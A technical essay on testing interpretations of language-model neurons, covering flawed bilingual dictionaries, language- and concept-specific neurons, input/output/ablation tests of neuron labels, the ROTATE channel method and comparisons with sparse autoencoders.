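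Kementchedjhieva and colleagues studied MUSE, a set of 110 automatically compiled bilingual dictionaries. Speakers of German, Danish, Bulgarian, Arabic and Hindi labelled the test dictionaries between their language and English. Names made up 24.9% of the pairs in the dictionaries that translate into English. A pair of names can be a correct translation, as with "Wisconsin" and "Wisconsin", so this figure isn't an error rate. The researchers removed about a quarter of the pairs in total, and fewer than 1% of the removed pairs were invalid, so no more than about one pair in 400 was wrong.

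Names can still distort a test. The English-German and English-Danish dictionaries share 279 name pairs, and one translation system got 89% of them right in German but only 51% in Danish. The researchers suspected that the result depended on how similar the training texts were in the two languages. When they used less similar texts for German and English, accuracy on names fell from 83% to 38%, while accuracy on ordinary nouns fell only from 69% to 64%.

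The dictionaries also lacked many correct translations. For English to Bulgarian, one system seemed to beat another by 6.7 percentage points. It was the only one credited with a correct answer on 125 words, but for 54% of these the other system had given a different form of an accepted word, and for 19% it had given a missing synonym or sense. Only 27% were real errors. The second system was the only one credited on 50 words, and half of the first system's answers to those were wrong. The corrected lead is therefore

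(0.27 × 125 − 0.50 × 50) ÷ 1,125

or about 0.8 points. The paper prints the same calculation but gives the result as 0.1%.

A prepared set for a relation score can have the same gaps, so it should list every acceptable target for each source word, including forms such as "шегата".

### How bad pairs change a relation score

Suppose we test an attention head on 200 English-Spanish pairs, of which 60 are bad, and require a relation score of at least 15%. We use a head because a single neuron could score at most 10% on 200 one-to-one pairs with k = 10.

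In the first case, the head really does translate some words. It scores 0.20 on the 140 valid pairs but only 0.02 on the bad ones, which are misaligned. Its total score is

(140 × 0.20 + 60 × 0.02) ÷ 200 = 0.146

so it just misses the threshold, and we would wrongly conclude that it doesn't translate. With these scores, 56 bad pairs are enough to make it fail.

In the second case, the head only copies. The 60 bad pairs are names with the same spelling in both languages, and the head scores 0.90 on them and zero on the true translations:

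(140 × 0 + 60 × 0.90) ÷ 200 = 0.27

This head passes easily although it can't translate any words. Copying 34 names, or 17% of the set, would be enough to take it past 15%, and names make up more than 17% of MUSE.

English names often keep their spelling in Spanish or German but not in Arabic, Hindi or Bulgarian, which use different scripts. A copying head could therefore pass a translation check for German and fail it for Arabic, and someone might wrongly conclude that the head translates only between European languages.

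### Auditing a set of pairs

A set of 200 pairs is small enough to check completely. For a larger one, we can audit a sample:

1. Draw about 100 random pairs for each language. If we sampled from all languages together, most of the pairs would come from the largest ones.
2. Have people who know both languages label each pair without seeing its score. Useful labels are "correct", "correct in another form or sense", "identical name or number", "wrong language", "unrelated" and "unsure". A second person should label some of the same pairs so that we can measure agreement.
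3. Report the share of bad pairs with a confidence interval.
4. Compute the relation score again without the bad pairs, and report both scores.
5. Shuffle the targets among the sources and compute the score once more.
6. Score the pairs with identical source and target strings separately.

If 12 of 100 sampled pairs are bad, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 20%. Even if none of the 100 were bad, the true rate could be nearly 4%. If a head scores 0.14 on the full set and the bad pairs all score zero, its score on the valid pairs is 0.14 divided by the share of valid pairs. With a bad-pair rate of 7% to 20%, that is between about 0.15 and 0.18, so the head probably belongs above a 0.15 threshold.

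People should label the pairs before anyone sees the scores, because labelers who know the scores may be tempted to find fault only with the pairs that the head missed. When only a sample has labels, the corrected score should come from that sample, because removing its bad pairs from the full set would still leave the bad pairs that nobody labeled.

Shuffling the pairs exposes a head that promotes the same Spanish words after every English word, but it doesn't expose copying. After a shuffle, "Skype" is no longer paired with "Skype", so a copying head's score drops just as a translating head's would. Scoring pairs of identical strings separately reveals copying. This group should also include near-identical pairs, such as "Mexico" → "México", and real translations with the same spelling, such as "animal" → "animal". These are valid pairs, but we can't use them to tell whether the head translates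 or copies.

### Extraction errors and learned associations

A pair like "March" → "novembro" may come from a mistake in how we extracted it, or the model may have learned to connect the two words. If the pair came from parallel text, we can check the original sentences. If they describe different dates, the pair is an extraction error and isn't evidence about the model.

If the pair came from the model's weights, we first repeat the extraction and check the raw tokens, the sign of the activation and the direction of the pair. Then we write new sentences containing "March" and compare how strongly the component promotes "novembro" and "março", the Portuguese word for March. We do the same for "April" and "May". The results could point to any of these explanations:

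- The component promotes "março" more than "novembro" after "March". The original pair was probably an extraction error, or a weak association that isn't typical.
- It promotes all Portuguese months about equally after any English month. It connects two classes of words, and someone has read a specific pair into them.
- It consistently promotes "novembro" most after "March" but not after the other months. The model has probably learned a wrong association.

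If the training text is public, we can search it for the source of a learned error, as Gerstner and Schütze did for the OLMo neuron that promotes "when" after "at".

Bad parallel text can cause both kinds of error. Kreutzer and colleagues studied a translation model trained partly on WikiMatrix and CCAligned. Across 21 languages, its translation quality correlated at 0.44 with the share of sentences judged correct in the audit, 0.66 with the amount of data, and 0.73 with the product of the two, which estimates the number of good sentences. This is consistent with bad data harming the model, but a correlation across 21 languages can't prove it.

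We shouldn't use a model's training corpus to decide whether its word pairs are valid. If the model learned from the corpus that "March" means "novembro", the corpus will contain the same mistake. When the model has learned a wrong association, we should remove the pair from the translation test but keep it in the description of the component.

### Language, script or meaning

A neuron whose list contains words from several languages may respond to those languages, to their writing system or to what the words mean. Comparisons like these help to separate the three:

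| Comparison | Language | Script | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same Serbian sentence in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | Same | Different | Same |
| Spanish "frío" (cold) and "perro" (dog) | Same | Same | Different |
| German "kalt" and Spanish "frío" | Different | Same | Same |
| German "kalt" and Russian "холодный" (cold) | Different | Different | Same |

The last comparison is the best test of whether a neuron responds to meaning, because the two words share no alphabet or fragments that could explain a response to both.

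### Neurons in a translation model

In his master's thesis, *Analysis of Neurons in a Transformer Neural Machine Translation Model*, Ruiz Wilson (2024) looked for neurons that favour particular languages in the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta. He projected the output vectors of the last layer's 4,096 neurons onto the vocabulary and listed the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens for each neuron. He estimated the probability that each token belonged to each language from 243 million tokens of text in 108 languages. He then added up these probabilities by language over each neuron's list and looked for neurons whose totals were concentrated on a few languages.

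At first, almost every neuron seemed most strongly associated with English, and many also with Turkish and Russian. This was because the text Ruiz Wilson used for counting was 31% English, 24% Turkish and 15% Russian, but only 0.7% Spanish. A token equally common in English and Spanish was therefore 44 times as likely to come from the English part. He corrected this by giving every language the same weight. Anyone who uses a corpus to decide which language a word list belongs to needs a similar correction.

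After the correction, the neuron with the most concentrated list favoured Bantu languages, a family spoken across central, eastern and southern Africa. The Latin alphabet can't explain this, because many unrelated languages in the data also use it. But Bantu languages share many prefixes, and so probably many tokens, which means the neuron may promote shared word fragments rather than the languages themselves.

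The scoring method changed the label of another neuron, 2949. Judged by probabilities, the tokens it suppresses came mainly from English and Bosnian. Ruiz Wilson also tried TF-IDF, a score that gives less weight to tokens found in many languages, and this pointed to Serbian, Bosnian and Macedonian. He prefers the second result, which makes more linguistic sense. But he notes that TF-IDF gives a high weight to characters from rarely used alphabets, so it favours groups of languages that share a script. Serbian and Macedonian Cyrillic have letters such as "љ" and "њ" that Russian and Bulgarian lack. A neuron that suppressed tokens with these letters could produce the same result without otherwise distinguishing languages.

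Serbian in Latin letters was associated with a different neuron, number 2088, along with Croatian, Bosnian, Slovenian and both written forms of Norwegian. Because the two alphabets went to different neurons, this is some evidence that script matters. But Norwegian isn't closely related to the other languages, so the neuron may simply be polysemantic. Another neuron was associated with nearly all languages about equally. It looked meaningless until Ruiz Wilson read its tokens and found that it suppresses punctuation.

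The thesis concludes that certain neurons influence the choice of output language, but it tests this only by examining their weights. We could test it directly by changing the activation of neuron 2949 while the model translates into Serbian, Macedonian and Russian. To separate script from language, we could also convert Serbian text from Cyrillic to Latin letters and compare the neuron's static scores for the tokens of both versions.

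### Neurons that respond to particular languages

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, looked for such neurons by running text in 21 languages through several models. They measured how often each neuron fired in each language and kept those that fired mostly in one or two. In Llama-3.1-8B, Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's set. The researchers mention the languages' close relationship and similar spelling as possible reasons.

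Chinese had 681 neurons, Hindi 781 and Tibetan 1,492, compared with about 380 for Swedish. The first three shared very few neurons with languages in the Latin alphabet. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that complex writing systems need their own neurons. The tokenizer may also contribute, because it can split text in less common scripts into many more pieces, each of which the model has to predict.

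They then asked the model six simple questions in each language while turning off the neurons for that language and strengthening those for another. With the top 5% of neurons, Llama answered in the intended language 55% of the time. These neurons clearly affect the output language, but writing in Japanese also means writing in Japanese script, so success there doesn't separate an effect on language from an effect on script. Changing Swedish answers into Danish would be a better test of language, because the alphabets are nearly the same.

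Counting how often a neuron fires can miss differences in how strongly it fires. For example, a neuron might have an activation of about 1 on English text and about 5 on text in every other language. Its firing rate would be the same in every language because its activation is always positive, but the size of the activation would almost perfectly identify English. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares a neuron's full activation distributions for each pair of languages. It computes the area shared by the two distribution curves, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they don't overlap, and divides the languages into two groups whose activations overlap as little as possible. The smaller group becomes the neuron's language set.

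The experiments used seven languages. To test the selected neurons, the researchers replaced their activations with the average from the other languages and measured the increase in loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the neurons for Chinese alone raised the loss on Chinese Wikipedia text by only 0.01. Replacing 232 neurons for Chinese and Japanese together raised the loss by 1.24 for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese. An increase of 1.24 means the model typically gives the correct token less than a third of its former probability.

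The paper attributes the Chinese-Japanese group to characters that the two languages share. Language family can't explain the group, since Chinese and Japanese are unrelated and have very different grammar. But the shared characters usually have related meanings in both languages, so meaning could also explain it. We could test this with Japanese text rewritten entirely in kana, phonetic characters that Chinese doesn't use. If the neurons respond to the Chinese characters themselves, they should activate much less on the kana version. The unusual spelling alone might also change their activations, so we would need to compare these neurons with others.

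Shared characters can't explain every such group. The method also found 78 neurons for Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese, although Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet. With only seven languages, it's hard to know what these neurons have in common. They might also respond to Korean or Thai, or they might reflect topics common in the texts for those three languages.

### The "kalter" and "fria" neuron

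One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct seems to respond to the same meaning in different languages. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* asked the model for the opposites of six adjectives, including "hot" and "cold", in nine languages, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the answers. This neuron, in layer 2, was among those whose contributions separated one adjective from the others. Its automatic description mentions "kalter" and "kaltes", forms of the German word for "cold", and "fria", which the paper identifies as Spanish.

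The usual Spanish spelling is "fría", and "fria" without an accent is the Portuguese form, so the language of this word is uncertain. A dictionary would normally list "kalt" → "frío", so an automatic check for exact matches would reject "kalter" → "fria". Reducing both words to their dictionary forms would show that they have the same meaning.

The German and Spanish words don't look alike, so shared word fragments probably don't explain why one neuron responds to both. Shared meaning seems the best explanation. However, the words quoted in the description all use the Latin alphabet, and although the prompts also included Chinese, Russian, Hindi and Arabic, the printed scores combine all nine languages. Separate activations for "cold" in each language would show whether the neuron responds to the word across scripts.

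We should also check the passages behind the description. The description of another layer-2 neuron, associated with "hot", lists "calent", "calore" and "insel". The first two look like words or fragments for "hot" and "heat", but "Insel" is German for "island". It could be a fragment of another word, a sign of a second concept or a mistake by the model that wrote the description.

The descriptions of language neurons can be just as puzzling. One neuron that separated the German prompts from the rest has a description about Dutch articles, and one that separated the Arabic prompts has a description about Korean grammar. The Dutch description could reflect features that Dutch shares with German, but the Korean one has no obvious explanation. A neuron may distinguish the languages in a small experiment without being specific to any of them. The researchers found hundreds of neurons that strongly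 encoded language and tens that encoded concepts. They found no neuron that controlled the output language by itself, and none that represented the relation "opposite" in every prompt.

### Concepts shared across languages

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, searched more systematically for neurons that represent the same meaning in several languages. They chose 200 word senses from WordNet, such as "earthquake", and collected English sentences with and without each one. They then used a translation model to translate the sentences into the other languages. For each language, they ranked the neurons of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, by how well their activations separated the two groups of sentences, and kept the top 500.

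By the end of training, two languages shared on average about a sixth of these neurons, or roughly 83 of 500. BLOOM-560M has nearly 100,000 hidden units, so two random sets of 500 would share only two or three. A stricter baseline would compare different concepts across languages, such as "earthquake" in Spanish and "house" in Hindi, because some neurons may do well on almost any concept.

Script explains part of the result. Pairs such as Hindi and Marathi, or Assamese and Bengali, which share a script, formed small clusters, and languages written in the Latin alphabet were strongly separated from the rest. But the Dravidian languages Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu were also very similar to each other, although each has its own script. Common ancestry or similar grammar may account for this.

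Before training, the first layer contained the most neurons that seemed to detect a concept, probably because an untrained model can still recognise repeated words and fragments. After training, the first layer still had many such neurons, but the languages shared few of them. Most of the shared neurons were in layers 10 to 17, where sharing is more likely to reflect meaning.

Because the sentences are translations, a neuron that seems to detect earthquakes in every language could instead be detecting a shared name or number, such as "Japan" or "7.1". An English sentence about an earthquake may mention Japan, a year and a magnitude, and its translations will contain the same information, often with the same digits. We could test for this by removing names and numbers, or by using sentences that people originally wrote in each language.

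Riemenschneider and Frank also fixed the activations of the 500 neurons found for a concept and had the model generate text without a prompt. Early in training, fixing neurons found with Spanish sentences about earthquakes led the model to write Spanish text about similar topics. By the end of training, the model usually wrote in English, often still about earthquakes. This supports the explanation that the neurons encode meaning, since they affected the topic without keeping the text in Spanish.

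The switch to English is weaker evidence, because a model with no prompt may write in English by default. Changing the neurons found with Swahili sentences never made the model write in Swahili. To interpret the switch, we would need to know how often the same model writes in each language when nobody changes its neurons.

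## Checking whether the relation describes what the neuron does

Suppose a neuron's word list contains "nurse", "surgeon", "midwife" and "paramedic", and blind annotators agree that these are medical jobs. The words are related, but the neuron may still do something else. We can test the label in three ways:

- Input test: write new sentences that mention medical jobs, and compare the neuron's activation on them with its activation on neutral sentences and near misses. "Teacher" is a near miss because it's a job outside medicine, and "bandage" because it's medical but not a job.
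- Output test: strengthen the neuron's activation and check whether the model becomes more likely to write the names of medical jobs.
- Ablation test: remove the neuron and check whether the model gets worse at predicting medical jobs while staying as good at everything else.

Near misses matter because a neuron that fires on all job titles, or on anything to do with hospitals, would still fire much more on examples of the relation than on neutral sentences about the weather.

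| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The label covers some of what makes the neuron fire. The neuron may also fire on other things. | The label is wrong or too broad, or the new sentences lack a context that the neuron needs. |
| Output | The neuron pushes the model toward the named words at the strength tested, which may be far above normal. | The label describes only what the neuron detects, or the neuron works mainly through later layers. |
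| Ablation | The model's predictions depend on the neuron. | The neuron plays no part, or other components can do the same work. |

The same label can pass a test of a neuron's input and fail a test of its output. For example, one neuron in OPT fires on "school" and then suppresses that word. The label "school" is still useful if we specify that it describes the neuron's input.

Researchers run many versions of these tests. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) points out that the field has no standard way to evaluate such descriptions, so scores from different papers usually can't be compared.

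### Written labels on GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues ran an input test on 300 GPT-2 XL neurons and found that even GPT-4's best labels were often wrong. The neurons often failed to activate on text that fit their labels and often activated on text that didn't. The researchers drew the 300 from about 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8. A label's score was the correlation between the neuron's real activations and the ones GPT-4 predicted from the label.

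For each label, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put each one in a sentence. They also searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covered them. In a manual check, over 95% of the sentences were valid. The labels had an average F1 of 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired labels with random neurons, so the labels contained some information about their neurons. But GPT-4's own scores didn't help identify the better labels, since their correlation with F1 was −0.1. This may be partly because all 300 labels had high scores, which left little variation.

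A wrong label can get a perfect score because GPT-4 scores it on only ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". Only a passage containing "2001" would expose the mistake. If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. An input test that includes a sentence for every word the label covers would catch the mistake.

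Vague wording can also make a label hard to test. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contain the phrase "related to". If a neuron is labeled "pizza and related food items", it's unclear whether "mozzarella" should activate it. It's best to write down which words a label covers, and which similar words it excludes, before measuring activations.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the neurons as their labels suggest. They took tasks that the model solves reliably, such as completing "The capital of Canada is", and replaced the activations of selected neurons with those from a prompt about another country to see whether the answer changed to that country's capital.

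They did this for labels about numbers, verbs, times and locations, which together account for 27% of all the labels. They selected neurons in three ways: by GPT-4's label scores, at random, and by how closely their activations followed the relevant tokens. Neurons chosen by their activations had by far the largest effect. Those chosen by label had about the same effect as random neurons on most tasks, and a larger effect only for numbers. Replacing all the neurons in the layers together showed that the layers do carry this information, but the labels were a poor guide to where it was.

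The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer as predicted. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best followed the relevant tokens produced 80% of the effect, but that 20% is hundreds of neurons. The measure counts only changes in the final answer, so single neurons may still have smaller effects, such as slightly raising the logit of the correct capital.

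A large enough group of neurons can predict almost anything. Huang and colleagues trained a probe to predict from one or more neurons whether a label covers a string. Its F1 was 0.73 with 16 neurons that had similar labels and 0.69 with 16 random neurons. With one neuron, the scores were 0.60 and 0.29, respectively. So the more neurons we combine, the less we can learn from a good score about the labels we used to choose them.

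### Combining activating text with promoted words

GPT-4 had written these labels from text that activates the neurons, so unsurprisingly they were poor at predicting the neurons' effects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether adding information about a neuron's output gives better descriptions. Its example is a feature that fires on text about competition in business and finance but promotes words about war. A list of only the activating words or only the promoted words would be misleading, but together the two lists suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

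The researchers used features from sparse autoencoders and 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, 80 from each layer. They compared descriptions based on three kinds of evidence:

1. Passages that strongly activate the neuron or feature.
2. The top and bottom 50 tokens of its vocabulary projection.
3. The tokens whose logits change most when its activation is fixed at a high value, averaged over 32 random prompts.

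For the input test, a language model read each description and wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the neuron's average activation was higher on the first five. A description that has nothing to do with the neuron should still pass about half the time by chance.

For the output test, the researchers fixed the neuron's activation at several high values and had the model continue prompts such as "I think". They did the same with two other neurons chosen at random, then had GPT-4o mini pick the set of texts that matched the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time. They adjusted the activations so that each neuron changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same overall amount. Otherwise, one neuron's texts might have stood out only because that neuron had disrupted the model more.

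Descriptions based on activating passages did better on the input test, while those based on vocabulary projection or logit changes did better on the output test. The gaps were as large as 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the evidence generally gave the best results on both tests, improving on the best single method by 6 to 10 points for Gemma-2. For Llama neurons, however, a more elaborate method remained the best on the input test. It writes several descriptions from activating passages and keeps the one that best predicts activations.

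A neuron's input and output lists can therefore both be accurate without describing the same thing, so each needs its own test. Like all steering experiments of this kind, the output test fixes the activation at a high value for every token. This shows what the neuron can make the model write, but the neuron may never fire that strongly in ordinary text.

Promoted words can help when no activating text is known. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based descriptions to find inputs that activated some "dead" features in Gemma-2, for which no one had found activating text before.

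### The " an" neuron

GPT-2 Large has a neuron that promotes the token " an", with its leading space. It is a good small example because the predicted behaviour is simple. The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the next word, so it must already have some information about what that word will be.

Given a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", the model predicts " an" with a probability of 64%. If we replace "apple" with "lemon", it predicts " a" instead. If we then set one neuron, number 892 in layer 31, to the activation it had on the apple prompt, we restore half of the original difference between the logits of " an" and " a". Copying the activations of the entire layer restores 49%, which suggests that the effects of the layer's other neurons roughly cancel out.

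The effect comes from the neuron's output vector, which has a far higher dot product with " an" than with almost any other token, so the neuron directly raises that token's logit when it fires. The relationship also holds outside this prompt. In about 10 million tokens of varied text, the model predicted " an" more often when the neuron's activation was higher, and at the highest activations " an" was always the top prediction.

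The evidence from the weights, the intervention and ordinary text agrees, which is more support than most word lists have. But the intervention used only one pair of prompts, and restoring an activation shows that the neuron can help produce " an", not that the model depends on it. To test whether it does, we would remove the neuron on many prompts and check whether the model gets worse at predicting " an" but not other words. Good near misses to include would be "hour", which takes "an" although it starts with a consonant letter, and "university", which takes "a" although it starts with a vowel letter.

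A separate search for neurons whose output vectors have a high dot product with a particular token found one that promotes " though", but its activation was a poor indicator of when the model predicted that word. The neuron also promotes " however", so a test that counted only " though" would have marked many correct firings as errors. The list of words to test should therefore include close alternatives.

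*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* calls neurons like these next-token neurons and traces which attention heads activate them. One head activates the neuron for "number" in phrases like "peaked at number one", and another activates it in phrases like "mobile number". Someone who had read only sentences about music charts might label this neuron "rankings". That label would pass an input test but leave out the other contexts in which the neuron promotes "number".

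### Redundancy and broad damage

Removing a neuron may not change the model's answer even if the neuron matters. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a logit of 10 and "Lyon" a logit of 7, and two neurons each contribute 2 to "Paris". If we remove either one, "Paris" falls to 8 and is still the answer. If we remove both, it falls to 6 and the model answers "Lyon". If we tested the neurons one at a time and only counted correct answers, we might conclude that neither does anything.

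Measuring the lead of "Paris" over "Lyon" instead of the answer would show each neuron's contribution, since the lead falls from 3 to 1 in both cases. But even this can miss a neuron if later layers compensate for its removal by promoting "Paris" more strongly. In that case, we have to remove neurons in groups, or measure the neuron's direct contribution to the logit before later layers respond. A weak ablation result should therefore lower our confidence in a label less than a failed input test, where no backup can hide the effect.

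The opposite mistake is to take general damage for a specific effect. Suppose that removing a neuron reduces the lead of every correct answer by 2. If the model usually gets capitals right with a lead of 1 and colours with a lead of 5, it will now fail on capitals and still get colours right. We might conclude that the neuron is specific to capitals, when capitals failed only because they were the model's weakest topic.

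Control tasks don't automatically prevent this. In their work on attention heads, Elhelo and Geva used control relations that the model originally got right about as often as the relation being tested. This is much better than using easy controls, but two tasks with the same accuracy can have different leads. Comparing how much the lead changes on each task avoids the problem. In this example, the lead falls by 2 on both tasks, so the damage is general.

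If a neuron's activation is around 4 on almost all text, later layers may depend on that value, so setting it to zero to remove the neuron puts the model in a state it rarely encounters. Replacing the activation with its average over ordinary text is less disruptive and still removes the information it carries about a particular sentence. It also helps to measure perplexity on unrelated text and, for comparison, to remove random neurons from the same layer that have similar activations and equally long output vectors. A label passes the ablation test only if removing its neuron hurts the predicted behaviour clearly more than it hurts everything else, and more than removing the comparison neurons does.

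### Splitting a neuron before testing it

A single label will often fail these tests because the neuron represents several concepts. ROTATE, a method by Avrahamy and colleagues, splits a neuron's weight vector into directions they call vocabulary channels. We can test each channel separately.

The method looks for directions with high kurtosis in their vocabulary projection. Kurtosis measures how much of the variation in a set of scores comes from a few extreme values:

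kurtosis = average of ((score − mean) ÷ standard deviation)⁴ − 3

Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution and about 95 for a vector that gives 1% of tokens the same positive score and all other tokens zero. A vector with high kurtosis therefore strongly affects a small part of the vocabulary and has little effect on the rest.

The researchers tested this idea on neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. The median neuron in this group had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo. In another OLMo model, kurtosis was close to zero before training and rose sharply early in training, so high kurtosis isn't simply a property of the vocabulary.

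But kurtosis measures how concentrated the scores are, not whether the words are related. If half of the favoured 1% were sports words and half were legal terms, the kurtosis would still be 95. The comparison neurons already had clear themes in their vocabulary projections, so their high kurtosis is less surprising. A high value is a reason to examine a direction, but it doesn't prove that it has only one concept.

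To find a channel v for a weight vector w, ROTATE minimises this loss:

loss = −λ × log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first part of the loss favours high kurtosis, the rest penalises moving away from the original vector, and λ sets the balance between them. With λ = 0.3, one of the values the researchers tried, raising kurtosis from 1 to 9 lowers the first part by 0.48, so the total loss falls only if the cosine with w drops by less than 0.48. Without the penalty, the method could find a group of words that has nothing to do with the neuron.

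The search goes as follows:

1. Mask known glitch tokens.
2. Reflect w in a random direction, which changes where it points but not its length.
3. Adjust the reflection by gradient descent to reduce the loss, and save the result as a channel.
4. Mask the tokens whose scores are more than a set number of standard deviations from the channel's mean, so that they can't contribute to the next search.
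5. Start again from the original w, for 50 rounds in total.

Masking is needed because the search otherwise keeps finding much the same channel. In a test on 50 neurons, 20 rounds accounted for 78% of the gate vector's length with masking and 19% without it, by the researchers' measure. The results are also fairly stable, as matching channels had an average cosine of 0.90 across four runs from different random starting points.

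Most of the words in these channels are not on the neuron's ordinary list. In a check of 20 gate vectors from Gemma-2, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the original projection. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the middle of the vocabulary. The researchers take this as evidence that ROTATE finds words that direct projection misses. The original ranking also gives little support to most of these words, so the evidence that they describe the neuron has to come from the behavioural tests.

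### How the channels performed

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had a language model describe each channel from its top 50 tokens and passages that activated it. A language model then used the description to write 40 sentences that should activate the neuron and 40 that shouldn't. They counted a channel as faithful if the first group activated the neuron significantly more than the second, at the 5% level.

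They also ran a matching test. They took passages that strongly activated the neuron and, for each one, found the channel most closely aligned with the model's internal state. They gave a language-model judge the passage and five descriptions, one for that channel and four for channels of other neurons, and had it choose the description that best explained why the neuron fired. For comparison, they ran both tests on the sparse-autoencoder features most closely aligned with each neuron's weights, using two different sets of descriptions.

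| | Llama layer 18 | Llama layer 22 | Gemma layer 4 | Gemma layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness: autoencoder features | 0.45–0.49 | 0.41–0.46 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.35–0.37 |
| Faithfulness: random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Matching: ROTATE | 55% | 49% | 55% | 60% |
| Matching: autoencoder features | 40–44% | 40–41% | 36–42% | 42–49% |
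| Matching: chance | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

ROTATE beat the autoencoder features in every layer, but in three of the four layers, at most slightly more than half of its channels were faithful. The random baseline is also surprisingly high, at 17% to 25%. About 5% of channels should pass if the two groups of sentences differed only by chance. One likely reason is that 40 sentences on one topic differ from 40 neutral sentences in many ways, and a neuron may respond to any of these differences. Near misses would make it harder for a channel to pass the test for the wrong reason.

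The matching test is fairly easy because the four wrong descriptions belong to other neurons, so a judge can succeed by recognising the neuron's general subject without telling its channels apart. The test passages also come from the same 2 million tokens as the passages used to write the descriptions, so the two sets may overlap. A stricter test would use new passages and take the wrong descriptions from other channels of the same neuron.

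The simpler take-and-mask method, which works down a neuron's ordinary projection in batches of 50 tokens, failed both tests. On 20 Gemma-2 neurons, only 10% of these batches were faithful, and the judge matched them correctly 4% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. This suggests that we can't uncover a neuron's other concepts just by continuing down the list. It doesn't show that ordinary word lists are useless, because only the first batch is an ordinary list and the averages include the later ones.

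ROTATE finds its channels without running any text through the model, but the descriptions tested also drew on activating passages, so their scores don't validate word lists made from weights alone. The take-and-mask batches also used such passages and still failed. The matching scores also depend on a language-model judge, which is a reasonable substitute for a human annotator because it passed a statistical test for replacing one on a sample of 50 cases.

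The ablations don't depend on the descriptions or the judge. On the input side, the neuron's activation on a passage fell almost to zero only when the researchers removed the best-matching channel. Some of this contrast results from the procedure itself, because removing a channel reduces the neuron's input more when the channel is better aligned with the passage, and the researchers had picked the best-aligned channel for each passage. Comparing the channels with equally well-aligned directions that weren't chosen for their kurtosis would show how much the channels themselves add.

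On the output side, they inserted the neuron's output vector into a prompt that made the model repeat words, and measured what share of the generated tokens were in a channel's top 50. Removing that channel from the vector reduced this share by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel increased it by 14% to 24% on average, though the change varied widely between channels. This is good evidence that the output channels are separate. But the model was decoding an artificially enlarged weight vector rather than writing ordinary text, so we still don't know how removing a channel would change its normal predictions.

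One Gemma-2 neuron shows what the method can add. Its activation is positive on text about positive and negative values, and its output channels then promote "negative" and "positive", along with dashes and closing brackets. Its activation is negative on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817", and the channels then promote "wasn't", "until", "wait" and the Spanish "hasta". A single description would have to mix these two functions, which the sign of the activation separates.

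The researchers also merged up to 50 channel descriptions into a description of each neuron, and had a judge compare these with descriptions from other methods. On Llama passages with moderately strong activations, the judge preferred ROTATE's descriptions to the elaborate activation-based ones 63% to 69% of the time. But the researchers showed the judge only passages on which the neuron fired, which favours broad descriptions. One winning description covers the word "the", workplaces, strength, logins, geography and several other topics. A description this broad will also fit many passages on which the neuron doesn't fire.

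### Neurons compared with sparse autoencoders

Many researchers have turned to sparse autoencoders because they expect their features to be easier to interpret than neurons. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Ye, Suzuki and colleagues tested this by evaluating both on the same benchmark. They also included transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate a feed-forward layer using only a few features at a time.

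The table shows their results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. The description score measures how well a language model can use a written description to predict activations on new text. The edit score is the share of attempted edits that changed one fact about something, such as Japan's capital. For the last column, a person read the top ten passages for each of 50 neurons or features and looked for a pattern.

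| | Description score | Successful edits | Clear pattern, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.71 | 1.2% | 14 |
| Neurons, ten strongest per token | 0.77 | 0.9% | 18 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.2% | 15 |
| Transcoder | 0.79 | 1.0% | 27 |
| Neurons in an untrained model | 0.68 | – | – |

The autoencoder's advantage over neurons is small, and it almost disappears if we keep only the ten strongest neurons for each token. But those ten neurons account for only 16% of the variance in the layer's output, so a method that explains them well still leaves most of the layer unexplained. The transcoder did best with the human reader, but 16 of its 27 clear patterns were superficial, such as a particular word or punctuation mark.

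Ye and colleagues conclude that neurons should be a standard baseline for autoencoders, and the figures support that, but the results for neurons themselves are less encouraging. An untrained model scores 0.68, only slightly below the trained neurons' 0.71, and the researcher who read all the examples found no clear pattern for 36 of the 50 neurons. This researcher didn't know where each example came from, but later identified the plain neurons correctly 86% of the time from the size and spread of their activations, so the comparison wasn't fully blind.

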